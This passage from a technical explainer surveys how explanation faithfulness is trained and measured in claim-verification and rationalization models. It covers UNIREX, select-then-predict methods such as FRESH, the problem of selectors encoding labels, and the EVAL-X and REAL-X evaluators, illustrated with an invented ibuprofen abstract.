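The verifier in the first worked example gave REFUTES a probability of 0.90 on the full abstract, 0.35 without the marked sentence and 0.85 with that sentence alone. Its cross-entropy losses are 0.11, 1.05 and 0.16. With m = 1, L_comp is (0.11 − 1.05) + 1 = 0.06, so it has little room to fall. The shortcut model has the same cross-entropy in all three cases, so its L_comp is 1. Training would push it to be less confident when B and C are missing, and one way to do that is to start using them.

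L_comp and L_suff change the verifier. As in ParagraphJoint, the hard selection of evidence keeps them from adjusting the evidence head's own weights, so the head learns only to match gold evidence. UNIREX therefore mainly trains the verifier to depend on the evidence, rather than training the head to select evidence that describes the verifier.

Chan and colleagues built two versions with a learned evidence component. In *Dual LM*, the verifier and the evidence component have separate encoders, and L_comp and L_suff affect only the verifier. In *Shared LM*, they share one encoder, which learns from all four terms. The researchers also trained a Dual LM without L_comp and L_suff. Its two parts learn independently, so it amounts to an ordinary verifier plus a separate explainer trained on gold evidence.

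### What the extra terms achieved

The five datasets are SST (sentences from film reviews), Movies (whole film reviews), MultiRC (reading comprehension), CoS-E and E-SNLI. All scores are averages over three seeds. Plausibility is the token F1 against gold evidence. The label score is accuracy for SST and CoS-E and macro F1 for the rest.

| Dataset | Version | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Plausibility | Label score |
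| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST | Dual, gold evidence only | 0.142 | 0.255 | 71.5 | 94.9 |
| SST | Dual LM | 0.319 | 0.167 | 72.8 | 93.8 |
| SST | Shared LM | 0.302 | 0.113 | 70.7 | 93.7 |
| Movies | Dual, gold evidence only | 0.024 | 0.238 | 89.5 | 95.8 |
| Movies | Dual LM | 0.283 | 0.216 | 88.7 | 94.3 |
| Movies | Shared LM | 0.313 | 0.213 | 86.2 | 94.8 |
| CoS-E | Dual, gold evidence only | 0.180 | 0.390 | 69.8 | 64.1 |
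| CoS-E | Dual LM | 0.293 | 0.321 | 69.5 | 62.5 |
| CoS-E | Shared LM | 0.390 | 0.424 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| MultiRC | Dual, gold evidence only | 0.127 | 0.322 | 77.9 | 69.9 |
| MultiRC | Dual LM | 0.135 | 0.165 | 77.6 | 67.5 |
| MultiRC | Shared LM | 0.198 | 0.171 | 77.8 | 69.2 |
| E-SNLI | Dual, gold evidence only | 0.311 | 0.371 | 77.6 | 90.8 |
| E-SNLI | Dual LM | 0.335 | 0.346 | 77.5 | 90.5 |
| E-SNLI | Shared LM | 0.353 | 0.356 | 77.2 | 90.6 |

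Adding L_comp and L_suff to the Dual LM improved both faithfulness scores on every dataset, although the gains on E-SNLI were small. Plausibility hardly changed. Without these terms, the evidence selected on Movies matched the annotators' choices very well (89.5), but removing that evidence lowered the label's probability by only 0.024 on average.

Sharing the encoder made less difference. Shared LM had higher comprehensiveness than Dual LM on four datasets but worse sufficiency on three. When sufficiency is subtracted from comprehensiveness, Shared LM scores higher on four datasets, by at most 0.06. Scores varied by about that much between seeds, and on Movies the standard deviation of Dual LM's comprehensiveness alone was 0.217. Chan and colleagues report no results for Shared LM without the two faithfulness terms, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of sharing.

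With the extra terms, the Dual LM scored 0.3 to 2.4 points lower on labels than the version trained on gold evidence only. Part of this difference may be chance. On SST, the gold-only version scored 94.9, while an ordinary verifier, which should be equivalent to it, scored 93.8, the same as the full Dual LM.

The lead over post-hoc explainers is also smaller than it first appears. Chan and colleagues ran integrated gradients with only 3 steps, to keep the computation comparable, and it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.119 on SST. With the usual 50 steps it reached 0.265, much closer to the Dual LM's 0.319. On MultiRC, plain gradients applied to an ordinary verifier beat both UNIREX versions on both measures (0.222 and 0.120), but their plausibility was only 13.8. The main advantage of a trained evidence component seems to be that it produces evidence that looks right to people with little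 computation. On SST, the Dual LM produced its evidence more than 100 times as fast as 50-step integrated gradients, and annotating 0.5% of the training examples, about 35 sentences, was enough for fairly high plausibility.

### Faithfulness against accuracy

A verifier that must rely on its selected evidence may lose useful information. In the invented abstract, B and C each justify the label. If the evidence head selects only B, L_comp rewards the verifier for being unsure when B is removed, even though C remains. A careful reader would still be fairly confident, so in this case the loss discourages correct reasoning.

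Iwata and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Training Deep Models to Be Explained with Fewer Examples*, varied the weight on faithfulness and measured the effect. Their explanations consist of training examples instead of parts of the input. Applied to claims, such an explanation might be that an abstract resembles three earlier ones, all labelled REFUTES. A shared network f turns each input into a vector. The prediction model g puts an ordinary output layer on top of f, while the explanation model h computes

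h(x) = softmax(Σ_n α_n · f(x_n)ᵀ f(x))

Here f(x_n)ᵀ f(x) measures how similar the input is to training example n, and α_n is the influence of that example on each class. Training minimises

loss(y, g(x)) + λ · loss(g(x), h(x)) + η · Ω

where Ω penalises the use of many examples. The λ term penalises differences between the two models' predictions, and the faithfulness score is the share of test cases in which both choose the same class.

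The data were three small tables of measurements and a sample of 1,000 images, not text. With ten examples per explanation, raising λ generally increased faithfulness and lowered accuracy. At a moderate λ of 1, joint training kept accuracy close to that of a model trained for prediction alone.

In one of their baselines, they trained f and g for prediction, froze f, and then fitted h on top of it. The explanation model had full access to the prediction model's vectors, but its faithfulness was low when it could use only a few examples. Faithfulness rose once the λ term could also change f, so training the two models to agree helped more than giving them access to the same vectors.

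Agreement can also be misleading. On the images, faithfulness was high at large values of λ because training had become unstable. An explanation model can easily match a prediction model that assigns nearly everything to one class.

### Can a model learn to score well without being faithful?

The worry that a verifier reacts to gaps in a text rather than to the lost content is more serious when the verifier is trained to score well on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) dramatically raised a model's scores on these metrics without changing its predictions or explanations on normal test inputs. Their method works because full texts, evidence alone and texts with the evidence removed tend to look different.

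For example, suppose the shortcut model's encoder learns one more feature, which is 1 when an abstract is missing its findings, and the label head outputs 0.50 in that case. Comprehensiveness rises from 0 to 0.88 − 0.50 = 0.38, and sufficiency stays at 0. The label for a complete abstract still depends only on the word "worsens".

UNIREX trains on such shortened texts, and its faithfulness results use the same two measures, so we can't tell from its scores whether the verifier has come to rely on the evidence or has learned to recognise missing text. Some of its results fit either explanation. When Chan and colleagues trained a verifier on SST with randomly chosen words as the evidence, its comprehensiveness was 0.171, higher than that of 3-step integrated gradients on an ordinary verifier. With the words annotators had left unmarked, it was 0.242, about the same as with gold evidence (0.232),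 though sufficiency was clearly worse (0.357 against 0.249). The Dual LM also kept fairly good faithfulness scores on hate speech detection, a task it had not trained for and performed very badly. Chan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness carries over to new tasks, but a learned reaction to missing words would carry over too.

Retraining on masked texts deals with the unnatural inputs, because gaps become normal inputs for the model, as they are for Steerling-8B. Wiegreffe and colleagues used this method, called remove and retrain, in their masking test. But the retrained model is a different model and may learn to use words that the original ignored. The test is therefore more direct evidence of which words contain useful information than of which words the original verifier used.

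The objection about gaming is also weaker when the verifier was not trained on the measure. Such a verifier may still give odd predictions on shortened text, but it has not been trained to give predictions that raise a particular explainer's score. Comparing several explainers on one such verifier, as DeYoung and colleagues did, is therefore safer than comparing a verifier trained for high scores with one that was not.

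Neither reply helps with evidence that depends on its context. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained one model to answer from the human explanation and the answer choices, and another that also received the question. Adding the question raised accuracy from 68.6% to 80.8% on the second version of CoS-E. For example, "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" is a reasonable explanation, but it doesn't show what the question was. Training a verifier to score well on sufficiency is risky in such cases, because L_suff rewards the correct label even when the evidence alone doesn't justify it. Wadden and colleagues' pipeline learned from isolated gold sentences in much the same way, and it gave verdicts even when the evidence was insufficient.

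Editing a text instead of cutting parts of it avoids gaps. Replacing "worsens" with "aggravates" should leave the label unchanged, while reversing the finding in B and C should change it. Yeo and colleagues made both kinds of edit to the reasoning that Llama 2 wrote before its answers, first paraphrasing it and, in a separate test, inserting mistakes. One prompting method seemed to do well on the mistakes test, but they attribute this to its weak performance on the task, which made its answers more likely to change anyway. A label that flips after a relevant edit is good evidence of dependence only if it rarely flips after an irrelevant one.

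## What happens if the label must be computed from the evidence?

UNIREX rewards a verifier for relying on the evidence, but the verifier still receives the whole document. A developer can instead give the verifier only the evidence that a selector picks, so the label can't depend on a sentence the reader never sees. This setup is easy to train with gold evidence, because the annotations show the selector what to pick. Without gold evidence, the selector's only feedback is whether the verifier got the label right.

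### Learning to select from labels alone

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained a selector and a verifier together using only the labels. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a probability. The program then draws a yes-or-no choice for each word from these probabilities, and the verifier receives only the words that got a yes. Write z_t = 1 for a selected word and 0 for any other. The cost of a selection is

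cost(z) = (prediction − correct value)² + λ₁ · Σ z_t + λ₂ · Σ |z_t − z_{t−1}|

The second term penalises long selections, since otherwise the selector could select every word. The third penalises switches between selected and unselected words, which favours phrases over scattered words.

The invented ibuprofen abstract shows how the terms interact, if the selector picks sentences instead of words. Its verifier gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 with both B and C, 0.80 with only one of them and 0.10 with neither. With λ₁ = 0.02 and λ₂ = 0.01, the costs are:

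| Selection | Squared error | Length penalty | Switch penalty | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B and C | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| B and C | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| A and C | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| A | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.84 |

B and C together are cheapest, but only just. With a slightly higher λ₁, C alone would win.

Three sentences have only eight possible selections, but the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used average 145 words, which gives 2¹⁴⁵. The program can't try them all. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't work either, because a slightly higher probability for a word usually leaves the drawn selection as it was, and then the verifier's error doesn't change. The researchers therefore used REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning. The program draws a few selections, computes their costs and estimates the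 gradient as

average of cost(z) · ∂ log p(z) / ∂θ

where θ stands for the selector's weights. Following this estimate downhill makes expensive selections less probable. The estimate is correct on average but noisy, because one cost applies to the whole selection. A useful word drawn together with twenty useless ones is penalised along with them.

The method worked well on the beer reviews, whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. Of the words it selected for appearance, 96% came from sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for an attention model that chose about as many words. The figures were 95% and 88% for smell, and 80% and 65% for palate. But the researchers first had to filter the training data, because people who like a beer's smell tend to like its taste too, and a model could have learned to predict one rating from words about the other.

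Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, avoided REINFORCE by replacing the yes-or-no choice with a number that can be exactly 0, exactly 1 or anything in between. The program draws a random number k between 0 and 1 from a distribution whose shape the selector controls. It then stretches the number to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1, and clips it:

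z = min(1, max(0, −0.1 + 1.2k))

So k = 0.05 gives z = 0, k = 0.5 gives z = 0.5 and k = 0.95 gives z = 1. The program multiplies each word's vector by its z before the verifier uses it. When z isn't clipped, a small change in the selector's output slightly changes the verifier's error, so ordinary gradients can train the selector. The expected number of selected words also has an exact formula, so a developer can set a target of, say, 10% of the text instead of searching for a λ₁ that produces it.

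On film review sentences with five sentiment classes, this method reached 45.8% accuracy with about 40% of the words. REINFORCE reached 42.2%, and a model that read every word reached 47.4%. The drawback is that the method can select a word partly. Bastings and colleagues count every word with z above 0 as evidence, so a word that the verifier receives at a tenth of its strength looks the same to the reader as one at full strength.

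### Training the parts separately

FRESH avoids the problem by never training the selector through the verifier. It selects snippets using the importance scores of an ordinary classifier, then trains a new classifier on those snippets. Jain and colleagues compared it with a BERT version of Lei and colleagues' method. The table gives the average macro F1 over five random seeds, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

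| Dataset | Text kept | Full text | Joint training with REINFORCE | FRESH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SST (film review sentences) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 (0.47–0.84) | 0.81 (0.80–0.82) |
| AGNews (news topics) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 (0.90–0.92) | 0.91 (0.90–0.91) |
| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 (0.45–0.56) | 0.68 (0.59–0.73) |
| Movies (whole film reviews) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 (0.80–0.91) | 0.94 (0.93–0.95) |
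| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 (0.61–0.65) | 0.67 (0.66–0.67) |

FRESH did better than joint training on four of the five datasets. This compares the best variant of each method, chosen from four for FRESH and two for joint training, which slightly favours FRESH.

The spread between seeds may matter more to a developer than the averages. On SST, the best run of joint training beat every run of FRESH, while the worst was no better than guessing. FRESH was usually much steadier, except on Evidence Inference, where its best variant varied by 14 points and joint training by 11. Joint training also required a search over 20 settings of λ₁ and λ₂, and many of these runs selected the whole text or nothing.

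The method of Bastings and colleagues did poorly in the same comparison, averaging 0.60 on SST and scoring below 0.20 in some runs on AGNews. This is probably due more to the set-up than to the idea. Jain and colleagues kept the original settings, which suited older recurrent networks, and trained only the top two layers of BERT. They suspect that zeroed word vectors disturb a transformer whose lower layers can't adapt to them.

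They also let people take the verifier's place. Three annotators per example predicted the label from the evidence alone, for 100 examples each from Movies and MultiRC:

| Evidence shown | Movies, correct | MultiRC, correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold evidence | 99% | 87% |
| FRESH, one continuous snippet | 92% | 69% |
| Random continuous snippet | 84% | 65% |

On MultiRC, the FRESH snippets helped people on only four more questions than random snippets did. Yet the classifier scored almost as well on FRESH snippets as on full passages. Its score on full passages was already low, so one possible explanation is that it never relied much on the facts a person would need.

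### Solving the task from each sentence alone

Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, found support for this explanation with a different design, in which one BERT model both selects and predicts. The program pairs the claim with each sentence separately, and once with no sentence at all. BERT predicts a label for every pair. Its confidence c_i in pair i is the raw score of the highest-scoring label, before the softmax. Training minimises

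L = Σ w_i · ℓ_i, with w_i = exp(c_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(c_j / τ)

where ℓ_i is the cross-entropy loss for pair i and τ controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the most confident pairs. In use, the program outputs the label from the most confident sentence and shows that sentence as the evidence.

Suppose that for the ibuprofen claim, SUPPORTS always has a raw score of 0, while REFUTES has 0 without any sentence, 0.5 with A, 2 with B and 3 with C. With τ = 1, the weights are 0.03, 0.05, 0.25 and 0.67, and the losses are 0.69, 0.47, 0.13 and 0.05. The weighted loss is 0.11. Sentence A has little weight, so the model doesn't have to learn a label from a sentence that can't justify one. If A instead gave SUPPORTS a score of 3, it would have a large weight and a large loss, and training would make the model less confident about sentences like it. Every sentence stays in the sum, so training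 doesn't need sampling or REINFORCE.

The scores below are macro F1, averaged over three seeds:

| Dataset | BERT, full text | One sentence, trained on labels only | One sentence, trained on gold evidence too |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 90.2 | 90.1 | 90.7 |
| MultiRC | 67.3 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| Movies | 90.1 | 53.3 | 85.6 |

Reading one sentence at a time did not hurt performance on FEVER, but training on labels alone failed on Movies, where the model found 93% of the negative reviews and only 32% of the positive ones. Critics often praise parts of a film they dislike, so negative reviews contain many sentences that are clearly positive on their own. The model has to learn either to label these sentences negative or to give them little weight, and both make it worse at recognising positive reviews.

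The MultiRC result is suspicious because every question in that dataset is supposed to require several sentences. Glockner and colleagues found that the chosen sentences tended to share words with the question or the answer. A simple logistic regression on two counts of these shared words scored 58.1. They also grouped the test questions by how many of three single-sentence models had solved them. Ordinary BERT, reading the full passage, scored 93.3 on the 2,314 questions that all three had solved and 11.8 on the 641 that none had. BERT therefore probably uses much the same shortcuts, which we could not have learned from its accuracy alone.

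### A verdict that is a weighted average

A single sentence is too little when a claim needs several pieces of evidence, or when some sources support it and others refute it. Fajcik, Motlicek and Smrz (2022), in *Claim-Dissector*, let every retrieved sentence contribute to the verdict. For each sentence i, their model computes the probabilities P_i that it supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant, along with a non-negative weight g_i. The verdict is

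P(y) = Σ g_i · P_i(y) / Σ g_i

with "irrelevant" standing in for NOT ENOUGH INFO. Suppose sentences A, B and C have weights of 1, 4 and 5 and refute the claim with probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.95. Then

P(REFUTES) = (0.05 + 3.40 + 4.75) / 10 = 0.82

B contributed 0.34 of this, C 0.475 and A almost nothing. LIME and SHAP estimate such contributions from altered copies of the input, but here the contributions are exact because the model adds them up to compute its verdict.

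The weights seem to capture something that relevance alone doesn't. For each of 100 correctly labelled claims, the researchers took the sentence with the highest weight and, where one existed, another sentence that the model scored as at least as relevant. At least three of five annotators preferred the highest-weighted sentence in 73% of cases. The model's largest version labelled 79.3% of the FEVER test claims correctly, using evidence the system had to find in Wikipedia. The best competitor reached 79.5% with nearly twice as many parameters.

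The sum is exact for the probabilities, but the probabilities for one sentence may depend on the words of many others, as in ParagraphJoint. The encoder reads up to 500 tokens at a time, and an attention layer then passes information between these blocks. Another result suggests that the model often doesn't need complete evidence to get the label right. On FEVER claims that need more than one sentence, a smaller version of the model got 79% of the labels right, but its five top-ranked sentences included all the needed evidence for only 36% of the claims. When it got the label right without all the evidence in its top five, it either used lower-ranked sentences or guessed from partial evidence and the wording of the claim.

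### Pretrained transformers as selectors

*Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (Yuan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that BERT, though a better encoder, selected evidence less accurately than a small recurrent network. With the original design of Lei and colleagues, the recurrent network selected evidence for beer aroma with an F1 of 41.8 against gold evidence, while BERT reached 32.0. The researchers attribute this to BERT's final layer, where the vectors of different words are so similar that a selector can hardly tell them apart.

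BERT can also predict the right label from poor evidence. In 48% of the test reviews, it did so from a selection that covered at most a fifth of the gold words and was at least 30% punctuation, articles, prepositions and similar tokens. Ordinary English easily contains that many, so a stricter count is more informative. In 12% of the reviews, such tokens made up at least half of the selection.

Yuan and colleagues solve this by splitting BERT's twelve layers in two. The first seven select the evidence, while the vectors are still distinct, and the remaining five predict the label. During training, the predictor also learns from the full text. With 10% of each review selected, evidence F1 for aroma rose to 64.0, twice that of the original design with BERT, while label accuracy rose only from 84.0% to 85.5%.

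*Learn from A Rationalist* (Dai and Goebel, 2026) presents a method for training smaller models, which struggle because the selector and the verifier each need the other to be good before they can learn. The method first trains a large selector and verifier built on BERT-base. The small models then learn from the labels and also imitate the large models' selections and predictions. The program makes predictions with hard choices of 0 or 1 but computes gradients as if the choices were soft. This method significantly improved the small models' predictions on film reviews, with a target of about 26 selected tokens out of 256.

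### What does "faithful by construction" guarantee?

Jain and colleagues call FRESH "faithful by construction" because the final classifier reads only the snippet. This guarantee is useful. For example, if no word in the snippet reveals a patient's sex, the classifier can't have picked it up from words elsewhere in the document.

The guarantee holds only if the program removes the unselected words before the verifier's encoder runs. FRESH does this, and so does the method of Dai and Goebel, which sets the vectors of unselected tokens to zero at the input. Based on its equations, the split BERT of Yuan and colleagues appears to zero vectors inside the network instead. The remaining vectors may contain information from the text the selector rejected, as in ParagraphJoint.

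Even where the guarantee holds, it doesn't cover the selector, which reads the whole input. One selector might select the last sentence of the ibuprofen abstract because it states the finding, and another because it always selects the last sentence. The reader would see the same evidence in both cases. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't explain why it chose a particular snippet. A selector could even predict the label itself and encode it in its choice of evidence. The design of Glockner and colleagues is more transparent here because it chooses the sentence the verifier is most confident about, although it doesn't explain why the verifier is confident.

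The guarantee doesn't cover the verifier's use of the evidence either, because in claim verification the verifier also reads the claim. The shortcut model that reacts only to the word "worsens" would be faithful by construction if it were put behind a selector, but it would still ignore the evidence. Glockner and colleagues tested for this problem with 717 examples that pair similar claims with different evidence, so that a claim's wording doesn't reveal its label. The macro F1 of their single-sentence model fell from 90.1 to 65.1, about the same as for ordinary BERT. Training on gold evidence raised it only to 67.8. The model trained on labels alone still rarely selected the no-sentence option, so a reader would nearly always have seen a sentence beside the label.

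Finally, a verifier may not need the evidence it read to reach the same label. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, applied the usual faithfulness measures to select-then-predict models, which DeYoung and colleagues had declined to do. On film reviews, the basic design had excellent sufficiency (−0.024), but its comprehensiveness was only 0.210, below the 0.238 for random scores. The low comprehensiveness suggests that the selector left out many words that would have led to the same label. It doesn't contradict the guarantee, because the test presumably gave the verifier text that it never receives in normal use.

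### The cost of hiding context

A verifier that reads less can lose information, and some evidence makes sense only in context. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text classification models?* (2025) describes an extreme case in which the gold evidence covered only about 4% of each clinical report. Classifiers trained on the evidence alone did far worse than those trained on full reports or on reports with the evidence removed, so the rest of the text contained much of the information needed for classification.

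The obvious remedy is to select more text. FRESH lost nine points on SST, where 20% of an average sentence is three or four words, but only one point on Movies and MultiRC. Selection can even help when a long document contains many distracting passages. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) reports that language models extracted a paper's hypothesis with an average F1 of 0.39 from the full text and 0.50 from five well-chosen paragraphs. But the models were worse at extracting the statistical evidence behind the hypothesis from five paragraphs found by a standard search than from the full text. The amount of text needed depends on the task, and a developer has to measure it.

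Glockner and colleagues accept the loss and write that "we essentially buy faithfulness" by leaving out everything but the selected sentence. Their model can't work out what "it" or "the drug" refers to if the name is in another sentence. They recommend always showing users the evidence in its original context. This helps a reader notice that a sentence was about something else, but the verifier has already predicted its label without that context.

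Brinner and Zarrieß instead drop the requirement that the label be computed from the evidence. Their model learns to predict labels from full texts, and the same network also outputs a mask that scores each word for each possible label. To train the masks, the program makes two altered copies of the text, one that keeps the highly scored words and one that blanks them out. It runs both through the model and adjusts the masks so that the model still predicts the label from the first copy but not from the second. It doesn't train the model to classify the altered copies.

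| Method | Label F1, film reviews | Label F1, biology abstracts | Comprehensiveness, film reviews | Comprehensiveness, biology abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary classifier with Shapley sampling | 0.965 | 0.776 | 0.827 | 0.587 |
| Basic select-then-predict | 0.930 | 0.753 | 0.210 | 0.367 |
| Full-text classifier with learned masks | 0.975 | 0.777 | 0.851 | 0.697 |

The three other select-then-predict variants with label scores reached at most 0.955 on the film reviews and 0.703 on the biology abstracts, so training on full texts seems to avoid the loss of accuracy. The researchers attribute the small lead over the ordinary classifier to differences between training runs. The lead in comprehensiveness also calls for some caution, because the masks were trained on an objective very similar to that measure. Since this classifier reads the whole document, its evidence is no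 longer faithful by construction.

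## Can a selector pass on the answer through its choice of evidence?

A selector that reads a whole abstract can work out the label by itself and signal it to the verifier. Suppose it always picks sentence 1 when the abstract supports the claim and sentence 2 when the abstract refutes it. Here are three invented cases:

| Claim | Correct label | Sentence picked | Evidence shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
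| Ibuprofen worsens COVID-19 symptoms | REFUTES | 2 | Patients with COVID-19 who took ibuprofen did no worse than those who did not. |
| Vitamin D prevents fractures | SUPPORTS | 1 | Fractures are common in older people. |
| Coffee raises blood pressure | REFUTES | 2 | We recruited 200 adults who drank coffee daily. |

The verifier only has to learn that sentence 1 means SUPPORTS and sentence 2 means REFUTES. It would still get all three labels right if someone replaced the sentences with gibberish. The selector is *encoding the answer*, which means it signals the label through its choice of passages rather than through their content. The ibuprofen evidence happens to be good, so a developer who checked only that case would not notice the problem.

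The verifier can recognise the position of the evidence because many programs blank out the hidden text instead of deleting it. Deleting it may not hide the position, since background and methods sentences are worded differently. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) describes even simpler codes. A selector could pick the first word of a text for one label and the last word for the other, or full stops for positive reviews and commas for negative ones.

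A system like this is still faithful by construction, even though the selector has already made the decision and the evidence doesn't show how.

### Why joint training can reward a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, analysed methods that train a selector and a predictor together using only the labels. (The predictor corresponds to the verifier.) These methods maximise the average of

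log p(y | selected part of x) − λ · R(s)

where s is the selection, R(s) grows with the amount selected and λ sets the price. Two well-known examples are L2X, which selects a fixed number of features, and INVASE, which decides separately for each feature and pays for every one it selects. A feature can be a word, a sentence, a pixel or a column in a table.

In the invented ibuprofen abstract, sentences B and C contain the findings. Suppose the objective subtracts 0.1 for each selected sentence. A verifier that judges the claim by what the selected sentences say gives REFUTES a probability of 0.90 with B and C, for a score of ln 0.90 − 0.2 = −0.31. With C alone, the score is ln 0.80 − 0.1 = −0.32. If the selector can work out the label with certainty, a code that signals the label through the choice of one sentence scores ln 1 − 0.1 = −0.10. The objective therefore favors the code, which no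 term penalizes.

Jethani and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their first lemma assumes that the input fully determines the label and that there are no more classes than features. The optimal solution then selects at most one feature per input. In the proof, the choice of feature encodes the class. With D features, there are D ways to select exactly one, so the selector can assign a different feature to each class and the predictor can learn which feature stands for which class. Predictions are then perfect, and selecting more features would only increase the penalty for selection.

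Claim verification with three labels easily meets the second condition, because most abstracts have at least three sentences. Longer selections can encode more information. From ten sentences, a selector can choose none, one or two in 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 ways, which is enough to signal a label and how certain that label is. Jethani and colleagues prove a second version of the lemma for uncertain labels.

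The lemma describes the best solution, which training may not find, and it doesn't rule out genuine evidence. If one sentence settles a claim, selecting it scores as well as a code, and chance may determine which the system learns. If a claim needs two sentences, the code scores better.

### Leaving out the deciding feature

Jethani and colleagues also show that a selector can select relevant evidence but leave out part of the reasoning. Their example is a model that predicts whether patients with chest pain will die. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, heart imaging is the most informative next test. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can read the troponin value and select only the appropriate image. The predictor can infer the troponin result from the type of image it receives, so selecting troponin as well would increase the selection penalty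 without improving the prediction.

Their second lemma states this for any decision that branches this way, provided each branch uses a different set of features. The best solution under the joint objective leaves out features that only determine the branch. A doctor who saw the selected X-ray would not learn that the blood test was the reason for looking at it.

Jethani and colleagues tested this with artificial data. Each example had eleven random numbers, and the sign of the eleventh determined which of the others produced the label, so the eleventh always mattered. Across three versions of the task, L2X selected it in 24 to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38 to 47%. The lemma predicts 0%, and they attribute the higher rates to incomplete training in INVASE and to L2X having room for an extra feature.

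### Testing for codes with an independent evaluator

Jethani and colleagues propose testing for such a code with EVAL-X, an evaluator trained on random selections. A new model trained on the selections being tested could learn the same code, so its accuracy would not reveal the code. In EVAL-X's training, each feature is kept with a probability of one half, regardless of the input, and the evaluator learns to predict the label from what remains. A random selection has no connection with the label, so the evaluator can learn only from the content. After training, it receives the selections made by the method under test. If the method's own predictor does well on them and the evaluator does badly, the selections probably contain a code.

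They applied the test to MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. For each method, they chose the setting that selected the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within five points of a model that received the whole image. REAL-X is their own fix, described below, and BASE-X is a joint method that otherwise trains in the same way.

| Method | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of the evaluator |
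| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole image | 97.8% | – |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X reached 96.0% accuracy with a single pixel per image. The evaluator reached 11.4% from the same pixel, little better than guessing among ten digits. That figure isn't an exact measure of how much the pixel reveals, because the evaluator usually receives about half of an image and has almost never received just one pixel. But one pixel cannot distinguish ten handwritten digits with 96% accuracy unless its position signals the digit. Unfamiliar selections would be less of a problem with sentences, because a random selection from ten sentences contains exactly one about 1% of the time.

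Jethani and colleagues repeated the experiment with chest X-rays, about half of which showed an enlarged heart. A model that received the whole image was correct 78.0% of the time. L2X reached 75.0% and BASE-X 74.3%, but the evaluator reached only 54.0% from L2X's selections and 51.7% from BASE-X's, close to guessing. It reached 52.3% from INVASE's selections and did better with REAL-X's.

Two radiologists then ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. The average ranks were 1.08 for REAL-X, 2.29 for BASE-X, 2.85 for INVASE and 3.57 for L2X. The radiologists were judging plausibility, but their ranking is still relevant here. If a predictor is right 75% of the time from regions in which experts can't find the diagnosis, it may well be using something other than the regions' content.

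### When does a selection encode the label?

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define encoding precisely in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A selection encodes the label if learning that the selector chose a passage changes the label's probability, even when you already know the passage's content. The sentence about 200 coffee drinkers doesn't settle the label, but anyone who knows how the selector chooses can infer REFUTES from its choice of sentence 2.

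In *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024) set a stricter standard, under which the choice must also reveal nothing about the hidden text. They prove that a selector meets this standard only if the probability of each selection depends only on the content of the selected features, so changing a hidden sentence must never change that probability.

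Many sensible selectors fail this strict test. For example, if a selector picks the most relevant sentence, its choice of B reveals that C was not more relevant. This is hardly misleading, so failing the test is weak evidence against a system. A developer would do better to measure how much of the verifier's accuracy depends on what the selector's choice reveals.

EVAL-X only partly solves this problem. Puli and colleagues prove that a selection with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. But a limit on the amount of evidence can put that score out of reach, and then a selection that encodes may beat one that doesn't. They show this with images of four patches, two coloured and two with a cat or a dog, where the colour determined which animal picture counted for the label. Selecting the picture that counted but hiding the colour encodes, yet it scored −0.41, better than the −0.61 for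 always selecting the same animal picture, which doesn't encode.

Their own measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α · I(selection; label | selected content)

The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the selection itself reveals about the label beyond what the selected content reveals. With α = 20, the score for the fixed picture stayed at −0.61, and the score for the selection that hid the colour fell to −0.87. Like EVAL-X, this measure depends on trained models, so errors in those models can make the score wrong.

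### Training the predictor on random selections

REAL-X applies the principle of EVAL-X during training. It trains its predictor only on random selections of features, and trains its selector to choose features from which this predictor gives the right label. Because the predictor isn't trained on the selector's choices, selecting sentence 2 can't become a code for REFUTES. On the artificial data with eleven numbers, REAL-X selected the deciding number every time.

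The predictor now has to work with every possible selection of features, and the number of selections doubles with each additional feature. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE on the artificial data (2.6 to 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.1 to 3.1%).

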